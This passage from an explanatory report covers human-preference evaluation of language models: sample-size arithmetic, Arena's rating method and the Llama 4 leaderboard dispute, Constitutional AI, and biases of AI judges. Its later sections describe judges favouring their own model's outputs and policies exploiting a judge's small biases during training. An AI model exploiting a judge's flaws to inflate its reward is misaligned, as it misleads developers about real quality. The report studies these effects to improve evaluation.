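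Results from PluriHarms suggest that inconsistency doesn't simply average out. The more consistent half of the participants rated requests as 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. Removing the least consistent participants changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may be arithmetic, since someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether removing the least consistent participants would produce a better reward model.

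If labellers are making answers up, neither more of the same labels nor a more representative group of labellers will help. Developers should instead give some comparisons to the same person twice, change the wording or the order of the replies, and offer "no preference" as an answer. Where answers still change, they can rewrite the question or stop using that kind of comparison as evidence of what people want.

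Each of the three explanations is probably right about some comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better, and expect the most trouble with questions about values or unfamiliar subjects. Sending even a small share of comparisons, such as 5%, back to the same labellers a few weeks later would help a developer decide how to treat the rest, and would raise the labelling cost by about 5%. A majority vote is a poor way to settle comparisons on which people disagree with each other but repeat their own choices.

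## Testing finished models by human preference

A developer with a new model wants to know whether people prefer it to the old one or to a competitor's. The number of judgements needed depends mostly on how closely matched the two models are.

### Two ways to run the test

In a controlled head-to-head test, the developer picks a set of prompts, has two models answer each one, and asks labellers to choose the better reply without telling them which model wrote which. A program randomly decides which reply appears on the left, in case people favour one side. InstructGPT's main evaluation used this design. The developer decides who judges and by what criteria, but has to pay for every judgement.

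Finished models can also be compared on a public site where users type their own prompts, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. These users are unpaid, but the operator doesn't choose them and can't tell whether they checked a reply or just liked how it looked. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is the best-known such site. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival that inserts comparisons into ordinary chats and nudges users to continue with the model they preferred, which gives them some reason to choose carefully.

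### What precision costs

Suppose labellers would prefer the new model 52% of the time if they could judge every possible prompt. The developer wants a test that would wrongly find a difference between two equally good models only 5% of the time (5% significance), and that has an 80% chance of detecting the real difference (80% power). For a true win rate of p, the number of independent comparisons is about

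n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]².

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With p = 0.52, the numerator is 1.40 and the denominator is 0.02, so n is 70², or 4,900.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed | Cost at $1 to $10 each |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 | $19,600 to $196,000 |
| 52% | 4,900 | $4,900 to $49,000 |
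| 55% | 780 | $780 to $7,800 |
| 60% | 190 | $190 to $1,900 |

Halving one model's lead over another quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. Fewer than 30 independent comparisons would have been enough to show that labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, because InstructGPT won 85% of the time. Successive versions of a good chat model are usually much closer than that. Ties increase the number further. If a fifth of comparisons end in a tie and the developer drops them, the developer must collect about 6,100 comparisons to keep 4,900.

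Each new version writes new replies, so the developer has to run the test again. Testing ten candidate versions against the current model at this precision costs $49,000 to $490,000. Testing more versions also makes a false alarm more likely. If all ten are only as good as the current model, there is about a 22% chance that at least one will appear significantly better.

### When 4,900 judgements count as fewer

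The formula assumes that each comparison is independent of the others, but judgements from one labeller tend to resemble each other. Someone who likes bullet points will favour the model that uses them on prompt after prompt. If judgements come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between two judgements in the same group, then n judgements are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose 49 labellers make 100 judgements each and ρ is only 0.05. The 4,900 judgements are then worth about 820, which is enough to detect a 55% win rate but not a 52% one.

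The same thing happens when several people judge the same pair of replies. For two closely matched models, an agreement rate of 72%, typical of RLHF projects, corresponds to a ρ of 0.44. If ten labellers judge each of 490 prompts, their 4,900 judgements give as much information as about 990 independent ones. The more labellers agree, the less a second judgement adds, because it is more likely to repeat the first. A developer who only wants the overall win rate should therefore collect one judgement on each of many prompts, spread over many labellers. Measuring how much people disagree still requires more than one judgement per prompt.

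### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena began in 2023 as an academic project and later became a company. In June 2026 it reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes to date. The vote count probably includes votes on images and video, which Arena ranks separately. At $1 to $10 each, 82 million judgements would cost $82 million to $820 million.

A simple average of win rates would favour models that faced weak opponents. Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that reward models use, but with one score for each AI model rather than for each reply. Because the fit uses all the votes at once, it can rank two models that voters have never compared directly. Arena reports the scores on a scale like the one used in chess, where a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (University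 of Michigan, 2025) reports that different ranking methods can give different results from the same votes.

The leading models are now very close. According to 凤凰网, Claude Fable 5 led the text ranking in early September 2026 with 1507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505 ± 4 from 72,099. With a two-point lead, Fable 5 would be expected to win 50.3% of direct comparisons with Opus 4.6, and confirming that lead would take about 237,000 independent comparisons. Every model in the top ten had at least 1492 points, so the leader would be expected to beat the tenth model only about 52% of the time.

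Since November 2025, Arena has published a range of possible ranks beside each model's position. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire margin of error lies above its own. By that rule, Opus 4.6 could have been first.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

Voters tend to prefer long, heavily formatted replies. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, August 2024) added length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry fit as if they were extra competitors with scores of their own. Its measure of length is the difference between the two replies' token counts divided by their sum, so replies of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, and replies of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33. Headings, bold text and lists have similar measures.

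If the fit gives length a weight of 0.5, a model that writes twice as much as its opponent gets a bonus of 0.17, which by itself would produce a 54% win rate. If the model wins 54% of the time, the two models have equal adjusted ratings.

With this adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that length and quality can have a common cause. For example, showing the steps of a calculation makes an answer both longer and better, so the adjustment may remove credit the model deserves. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

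### Who votes

Anyone can vote, as often as they like. Arena's *FAQ* describes the voters as a global community of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, so they are not a sample of any particular population. A person who votes 500 times counts 500 times, so the problem of repeated judgements applies here too. Only votes cast while the models are anonymous affect the ranking. Since September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from people whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal.

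The companies that Arena ranks are also its customers. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. This is a reason to want outsiders to be able to check the scores, though it isn't evidence that payment affects them.

### Llama 4 and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

In April 2025, Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick and promoted its second place on the site. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the ranked model was an "experimental chat version" that wrote longer, more formatted replies with frequent emoticons. Adjusting for style moved it from second to fifth, and the version Meta released came 32nd. In a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was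 customised "to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could see what voters had chosen.

The ranking had measured a real preference, but for a model the public couldn't use. Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the site's rules had a more general problem. The paper examined data from 2 million comparisons involving 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

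"The Leaderboard Illusion" reported that companies could test many unreleased versions privately on Chatbot Arena, see the scores and then choose which version to release. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March. The researchers saw no private tests by academic laboratories.

Choosing the highest of many scores favours models that were lucky with their votes. After 3,000 votes in evenly matched comparisons, the typical random error in a rating is about 6 points. If a company tested 27 identical models and kept the best score, that score would be about 13 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between.

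LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was statistical noise. This is true, but a company that can pick the higher score benefits from that noise.

LMArena's reply is stronger on the size of the effect. The researchers' simulation suggested large gains, but the paper reports about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. That seems about right for luck alone, since the rough calculation above gives 14 points for 50 identical versions. An 11-point lead means a win rate of only 51.6%, but in September 2026 it would have covered most of the gap between tenth place and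 first.

Private testing also helps a company find the version that voters actually like best. LMArena considers this a benefit and says any developer can submit as many versions as the site has room for. But private testing makes the ranking harder to interpret, because a company that tests 27 versions can fit its model to Arena's voters more closely than a company that tests one.

The other dispute was about how the site's data was shared out. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. LMArena said that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that open models made up 40.9% of its official statistics. Adding the 8.9%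 that the paper counts separately for fully open-source models brings its total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

Access to this data could help a company train its models specifically to score well on the Arena. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a benchmark called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. This is a reason to suspect that training on Arena data also wins more human votes, but the experiment didn't measure that. As LMArena pointed out, ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an automated judge.

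### What has changed since

Arena has tightened some rules but kept private testing. Its policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allows companies to test several unreleased versions and sets no public limit on the number. The companies receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit, such as three versions at a time, and for every score to be published. Arena still shares conversations from these tests with the companies to help them improve their models.

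The rules for the resulting scores have become stricter. In May 2025, LMArena planned to mark a score only if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. Since September 2025, any model tested anonymously before release has a "preliminary" score until it receives enough new votes, though the policy doesn't specify a number. A company that wants a public score before launch must confirm in writing that it will release the same model that was tested, which addresses the Llama 4 problem. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had effectively disappeared from comparisons, while only 47 were officially listed as retired.

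Arena can now list a public model after fewer votes, which makes early scores less precise. Its 2025 policy normally required 3,000 votes, unless the margin of error was already small enough. The minimum is now 1,000, although Arena says it typically collects more. With 1,000 votes, the margin of error is more than 20 points either way, wider than the gap between first and tenth place in September.

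The source of the votes has changed too. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* says that in March 2026 it began an experiment that turns 10% of ordinary one-model chats into a comparison partway through. Votes from these comparisons have counted since May. Their prompts are longer and harder, and they bring two new biases: users favoured the reply on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena corrects for both by adding terms to the fit, as it does for length.

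### Why nobody can repeat the result

Anyone can check Arena's rating calculations by running *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's code for the leaderboards, on the votes that the company has published. But Arena releases only a fraction of its data, and recalculating ratings from old votes doesn't show whether new votes would produce similar ratings.

A true repeat would need the same kinds of prompts, voters and models, but these all keep changing. A model that Arena retired in 2024 was tested on that year's prompts against that year's opponents. The Bradley-Terry fit can connect it to a 2026 model through a chain of other models, but this assumes their relative strengths stayed the same as users moved from simple questions to long programming tasks. Singh and colleagues showed that retiring models can make ratings unreliable for this reason. Arena also revises its filters and sometimes the set of votes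 it counts. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four specialised leaderboards using only votes cast from 1 July.

A controlled test is easier to preserve because the developer can save the prompts, replies and instructions, and a second team of labellers can judge the same material. But saved prompts become less useful over time as people ask for different things and the prompts end up in training data.

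### What a win rate leaves out

Voters often can't tell whether a reply is true. *Style Over Substance* (2025), a study of human and automated evaluation, found that judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Asking for a separate judgement of accuracy helped automated judges but made no significant difference to crowdworkers, perhaps because they hadn't spotted the errors.

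In July 2026, Arena published an audit of its own votes. Automated search agents checked more than 1.3 million factual claims from text conversations and judged 87% true. An average reply contained about five claims, which works out to roughly two false claims for every three replies. Models that people preferred were only slightly more accurate, and most top models lost points when accuracy counted for more. Arena now offers a ranking that gives accuracy a weight of 25%, but users have to switch it on.

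A win rate also counts a slight preference as much as a strong one. A model could win 55% of comparisons because its prose is a little clearer, but recommend a dangerous drug dose once in every 500 replies. Even if labellers caught and rejected all those replies, its win rate would fall by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so rare, serious failures need separate tests.

Preferences can depend on things other than the text. Lambert notes that people may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it answers too quickly, and Scale AI adjusts its ratings for loading time. A developer comparing results from two sites therefore needs to know what each one adjusts for.

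Choosing the better of two replies is different from completing a task with a model's help. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, collected 1,015 sessions in which people used four models for tasks such as crosswords and summarising. Some models that did worst when evaluators judged only their output matched or beat the others when people worked with them. The models were from the GPT-3 era, but the distinction matters more now that people give models long tasks. Arena's leaderboard for agents, launched in June 2026, uses signals such as whether users download the finished file or have to ask again.

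## Automated judges in training and in evaluation

Human judgements are too expensive for every test of every new version of a model, so developers use automated judges for much of the work. Lambert puts the price of one AI judgement at under a cent and that of a human one at $1 or more. At those prices, the 4,900 comparisons needed to detect a 52% win rate cost less than $49 with an AI judge and at least $4,900 with people.

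Lambert's example of a judge is GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a careful judgement by a newer model can cost more. At the list prices in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026), a judgement costs 1.2 cents if Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads 1,500 tokens and writes 500 tokens of reasoning. Having the judge read the replies in both orders raises this to 2.4 cents, which is still only about a fortieth of the cost of a $1 human judgement.

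### How a judge reaches a verdict

To prompt the judge, a program fills in a template with the user's prompt, one or more replies, the criteria, and the required answer format. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two replies and picks the better one or declares a tie. In absolute scoring, it sees one reply and gives it a number. A rubric splits the verdict into separate criteria, and the judge marks each one as met or not.

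*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) notes that absolute scoring may miss small differences, and that its scores may shift more when the judge changes. But pairwise comparison requires many more judgments when there are many models. With 20 models, each prompt produces 190 pairs to compare, but only 20 replies to score.

Small changes in procedure can make an automated judge much more accurate. Lail and Markham had GPT-5.4 score four replies to each of 1,753 prompts from 1 to 10. The judge gave the correct reply the highest score 71.7% of the time. Telling the judge in one sentence what mattered for that kind of task, such as valid steps in mathematics, raised this to 74.7%. Averaging eight scores per reply raised it to 81.5%, and doing both raised it to 83.6%.

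The test counts ties as errors, so part of the gain from averaging came from breaking them. Ties fell from 20.4% of prompts to 4.5%. But outright wrong choices rose from about 8% to 14%, so many of the broken ties became wrong choices.

In pairwise comparison, the order of the replies can affect the verdict. A cautious developer runs each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time, and counts a win only if the same reply wins both times. Randomising the order requires only one run per comparison. It stops either model from benefiting from the order overall, but makes the gap between them look smaller. Suppose the judge picks whichever reply comes first on 30% of comparisons, and picks the new model's reply 60% of the time on the rest. With random order, the new model's measured win rate is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 60%, or 57%.

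The program can also read the verdict from the probabilities the judge gives to possible answers. If the judge gives a score of 3 a probability of 0.1, 4 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.3, the average is 4.2. This keeps some of the judge's uncertainty, which would be lost if the judge gave only one score. It works less well when the judge reasons first, because the reasoning usually commits it to one answer. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) handle that case by running the judge several times and counting how often it gives each verdict.

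### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* was the first documented large-scale use of AI-generated data in RLHF. The researchers wanted to make a helpful model harmless without human labels for harm. They wrote a "constitution" of short principles, 16 for each of two training stages.

The first stage produces examples for supervised fine-tuning:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply. In the paper's example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
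2. The program picks a principle at random and asks the model to criticise its own reply. The model writes that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. The program asks for a revision, and the model now advises against the hacking.
4. The program repeats the critique and revision with newly drawn principles, until it has four revisions.
5. A pretrained model trains on the revisions from 182,831 prompts, together with ordinary helpful replies.

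The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and asking large models for a revision without a critique worked almost as well. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they may make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

In the second stage, a separate model, the judge, replaces the human labeller. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to each provocative prompt. The judge receives the conversation, one randomly chosen principle and the two replies, labelled A and B. One principle is to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge's probabilities for A and B become the training label. The researchers combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained one reward model on both, and then ran reinforcement learning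 as usual.

Using probabilities as labels limits the gap between the reward model's scores. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.7, the reward model's loss is lowest when A scores log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, higher than B. When the judge reasoned first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, which would make the gap much larger, and the trained model's replies became more extreme. The researchers therefore restricted these labels to between 0.4 and 0.6, which limits the gap that minimizes the loss to 0.41.

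Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human labels for harm, and the new models almost never gave evasive refusals. But the comparison somewhat favoured the new method. The crowdworkers were told to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were harmless. The people whose labels trained the other models had looked only for harm, and had often preferred evasive replies. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from clearer instructions, which human labellers could also have followed.

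The AI labels didn't prevent over-optimisation either. With too much training, the model became harsh towards users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative prompts.

People still wrote the principles and judged helpfulness, but changing the definition of harm used in training became much cheaper. At current prices, relabelling all 182,831 comparisons under a new principle would cost less than $1,900 with an AI judge and at least $180,000 with people.

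### AI feedback and rubrics as rewards

AI feedback is now used for much more than making models harmless. Early studies found that it could replace human preference labels completely, but they mostly tested chat. According to Lambert, later work with broader tests got the best results by sending the hardest comparisons to people. He recommends that newcomers start with AI feedback, and expects larger projects to add human data eventually. Companies still treat their human data as a major advantage, although there is little public research on what it adds.

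Rubrics extend AI feedback to tasks that have no single correct answer but have requirements a judge can check. In one of Lambert's examples, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Some of the rubric's ten criteria are hard rules, such as naming exactly five artefacts from different cultures and periods, and others are general principles, such as avoiding irrelevant detail.

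A language model usually writes a separate rubric for each training prompt. One published template for science questions specifies 7 to 20 criteria, with weights of 1 to 5 for good features and −1 or −2 for common mistakes. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for the right conclusion, 3 for showing the calculation and 1 for an example, and the reward is the share of available points that a reply earns. A reply with the right conclusion and the calculation gets 8/9, or 0.89. A reply with the calculation and an example but the wrong conclusion gets 4/9, or 0.44. Reinforcement learning then makes replies like the first more likely.

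Flaws in the criteria or the judge make the reward worse. A rubric that omits safety gives no credit for it, and the social-harmony criteria described earlier rewarded models for not correcting users' factual errors.

### The early evidence for automated judges

The case for using these judges in evaluation began with Zheng and colleagues' 2023 study, which also introduced Chatbot Arena. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on six models' answers to the 80 questions in the MT-Bench test. GPT-4 agreed with the human judges on 85% of comparisons, and the human judges agreed with each other on 81%. These figures exclude ties, including cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the replies swapped places. With ties included, the rates were 66% and 63%.

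Agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched models to almost 100% for very different ones. GPT-4 was therefore least reliable when comparing two versions of a good model, which is the comparison developers most often need.

GPT-4 also accepted incorrect mathematics answers in 14 of 20 trials, although it could solve some of the same problems by itself. Giving it a reference answer that it had worked out separately reduced this to 3. When people who had disagreed with GPT-4 read its explanation, they were willing to change their vote 34% of the time. GPT-4 may have corrected their mistakes or persuaded them without being right, so people who check a judge should vote before they see its verdict.

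An early concern was that automated judges favor longer answers. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by adding a reworded copy of a list already in the answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time. According to Maia Polo and colleagues, Dubois and colleagues showed that judges strongly preferred longer replies and introduced a length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, an automated test of instruction-following. This version estimates what a model's win rate would be if its replies were as long as its opponent's.

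### Position, length and self-preference

Newer judges still have position bias, and its size varies greatly. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared pairs of summaries in both orders. Swapping the order changed the winner in 24% of cases for the most consistent judge, GPT-OSS-120b, and in up to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

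Even the direction of a judge's position bias can change between studies. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the first reply on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, the same model favoured the second reply in 273 of the 329 cases where order seemed to affect its verdict, and the first in 27. Developers therefore can't measure a judge's position bias once and apply the same correction everywhere.

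The bias is strongest when the replies are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Scoring one reply at a time doesn't entirely avoid the problem. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the options within a rubric also affects scores.

Length bias looks much smaller than it did in 2023. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found almost no correlation between their verdicts and the difference in length between replies. The highest correlation was about 0.01. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), automated judges preferred the longer reply 53.7% of the time. Norman and colleagues warn against assuming the problem is solved, because they used only one judging prompt and switched off the models' built-in reasoning.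 A policy trained against a judge may also exploit a preference too small to matter in ordinary tests.

Self-preference is harder to measure, because a judge may rank its own model's replies highly for the good reason that they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) criticises earlier measurements for confusing the two. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, deal with this by holding the reply fixed and calculating

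self-preference = average rank from the other judges − rank from the reply's own model.

One study tested whether models favour their own answers when they act as judges. It used 620 questions that American doctors had asked at work. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each answered every question and ranked all eight answers without knowing which model wrote which. The study then compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other judges gave it. For example, if a model ranked its own answer 3 and the others ranked it 4.2 on average, the result was +1.2. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Telling the judges who wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect, so it probably doesn't depend on knowing the author.

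One proposed explanation is that judges rate text higher when it is easy for them to predict, and a model's own text is usually the easiest. The experiment shows that the judges differed from one another, but not which of them a doctor would agree with.

Stronger evidence that self-preference leads to errors comes from tasks a program can check. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured how often judges marked a criterion as met when the reply had definitely failed it. On programming problems, GPT-5 made this mistake about 20 times as often for its own code as for code from unrelated models. But it was right on 97% of all criteria, so the large ratio reflects a small number of errors. On HealthBench, a test of medical chat with more subjective criteria, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points.

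Self-preference isn't universal. Pombal and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick judged its own medical replies less leniently than other models' replies, and *UDA* (2025) reports that on one benchmark some judges overrated their own answers and others underrated them. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it.

### Consistent judges that disagree with people

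An automated judge can give the same verdict every time and still be biased. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 on a measure of repeatability where 1 is perfect, yet it chose the answer in one of the two positions in 69% of its comparisons.

High agreement with people can also mislead. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human label 84.9% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51. Chance agreement, the explanation Norman and colleagues give, accounts for only part of this gap. If it were a third, as they suggest, kappa would be 0.77. Ties probably explain much of the difference, because the agreement rate leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them.

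A judge can be fairly good at predicting which answer people prefer but poor at identifying which one is wrong. In a comparison of 21 judges, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, where the labels are preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, where they reflect objective correctness.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models score each of 300 replies three times. Llama 3 8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of replies, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. The models' scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, with the average human score, where 1 would be perfect. The nine human raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other, so human disagreement can't explain the models' low correlations. These were weak judges, and the replies came from a very small GPT-2 model, so the results provide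 little evidence about the best current judges.

Automated judges can agree with each other and still disagree with people. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2026), Hamna, Bhat and colleagues worked with Indian health organisations and paid native speakers to write 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. One example given to the writers came from someone with low blood pressure who wanted to fast for the festival of Shivratri. Native speakers and two automated judges, GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M, then rated three models' replies for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness.

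The two judges' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with people's scores. The judges gave nearly everything close to full marks, while people's scores varied much more. On average, the judges and people ranked the models in roughly the same order. In direct comparisons, however, people preferred Qwen3's replies to Sarvam-M's, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M's.

The three-point scale may explain part of the low correlation, because scores vary little when a judge gives almost everything the top score. The people were ordinary users, so when they disagreed with a judge about medical accuracy, they may sometimes have been wrong. But they were much better able to tell whether a reply was clear and useful to someone like them. A developer who checked GPT-4o only against Sarvam-M would have overestimated how well GPT-4o represented those users.

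### Agreement with whom?

Narayanan (2026) argues in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* that the usual way of reporting a judge's quality leaves out half of the information. The evidence comes from SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The same judge, Qwen2.5 32B, had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' scores and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. A reader who saw only one of these numbers would call the judge fairly good or useless, depending on which number it was.

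Each crowdworker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. Across six judges, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest, correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06. This suggests that the judge's low correlation with the crowdworkers wasn't due to a lack of capability. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge did.

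The experts and the crowdworkers seem to have been measuring different things. Which of the 16 systems wrote the summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, which is what chance would produce. The article being summarised explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores. The crowdworkers' ratings were therefore almost useless for finding the best system, even though the crowdworkers agreed with each other.

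A standard correction for noisy raters would miss this problem, because both groups' average scores were reliable. Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right. The experts also had an advantage in consistency, because they saw each other's scores before rating a second time. The evidence comes from only one dataset, and few others keep two groups' ratings of the same items separate.

Given this result and Zheng and colleagues' range of 70% to almost 100%, a claim such as "85% agreement with humans" is hard to interpret without more detail. The number depends on who the people were, how similar the replies were and how ties were handled. Developers should check a judge against people like the intended users, or against experts if the question is about accuracy, using replies as similar to each other as the ones they need to compare.

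### Are human labels noisy and AI labels biased?

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. If this is right, collecting more judgements improves accuracy much more with people than with an automated judge. The typical error in a win rate from n independent, unbiased human comparisons is about 50/√n percentage points. An automated judge whose bias shifts the win rate by 3 points will stay 3 points off however many comparisons it makes. About 280 human comparisons would then be as accurate as an unlimited number from that judge.

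AI labels have little noise when a developer repeats exactly the same request with settings that minimise randomness. Norman and colleagues cite evidence that, with more random settings, the share of verdicts that stay the same on repetition can fall to 70%. Lail and Markham's gains from averaging eight scores also suggest a good deal of noise. Even a judge that always gives the same answer to the same request may change it when the replies swap places.

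The claim that human labels have little bias is weaker. Labellers' preferences for agreeable or confident replies don't disappear with more labels, and SummEval's crowdworkers agreed with each other, but their ratings had little to do with which system was better. Tiwari's human ratings had hardly any noise. The rule seems useful as a warning against trusting an automated judge just because it has made 100,000 comparisons, but it doesn't ensure that a large set of human labels measures the right thing.

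### Repeating an automated evaluation

Automated evaluation can be much easier to reproduce than human evaluation. If a developer publishes the prompts, replies and judging template, and uses a model whose weights anyone can download, another team can run the same judge years later. Reading the verdict from probabilities also removes the randomness of generating text. But running a judge locally doesn't guarantee identical scores, since neither of Tiwari's local judges repeated every score exactly. The other team also needs the same software and settings.

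The company that provides a commercial judge controls the judge model. Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes update hosted models without announcing it, so they describe their results as a snapshot of March and April 2026. If a score rises between spring and autumn, the tested model may have improved or the judge may have changed. A company can also withdraw a judge, and then nobody can repeat the evaluation.

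The data also has to remain available. In August 2026, Narayanan found that SummEval's official download no longer worked without a login. Narayanan instead used a copy from another project and checked it by recalculating agreement statistics published in earlier papers.

Open judges may be less accurate. On JudgeBench, GPT-OSS-120b had a kappa of 0.69, compared with 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. A developer who wants to track progress over several years could run a fixed open judge on every version and use the strongest available judge for current decisions. If the two judges disagree about a new version, the developer can look at the replies they judged differently.

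### Training and testing with similar judges

Using the same judge to train and test a model makes the evaluation circular, because replies the judge overrates count as improvements in the test. The GPT-4o update had the same problem with user approval.

Using the same judge in training and evaluation can greatly inflate a policy's win rate. In the three-reply example, training at β = 0.5 with a judge that overrates reply 3 raises that reply's share from 10% to about 66%. If the same judge then compares the policy with the reference model, splitting ties equally, the policy's win rate is 85%. The win rate would be 48% under a judge who knew the replies' true values.

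Testing with a different judge from the one used in training helps if the two make different mistakes. But Pombal and colleagues found that judges can also favour other models from their own family, and they point out that most models are probably related to some degree, because developers train on similar data or on each other's outputs. A developer might use Claude to write the training examples, GPT to label preferences and Gemini to run the test, and all three might still overrate the same confident tone.

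Pombal and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which models keep improving by their own standards without getting better at the task. They don't test this directly, so how often it happens is unclear. *Constitutional AI* partly avoided the loop because crowdworkers compared the final models. For tasks such as programming, a developer can run the code instead of having another model judge it. For open-ended replies, a panel of judges from several companies can expose errors that only one judge makes, but if they all make the same mistake, they will still agree.

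## Combining human and automated judgements

Human labels can reveal a mistake that every automated judge makes, unless people make it too. Many developers therefore have a judge score every reply and pay people to label a small share of them. The usefulness of those labels depends on which replies people see and how the developer uses the labels.

### Auditing a sample

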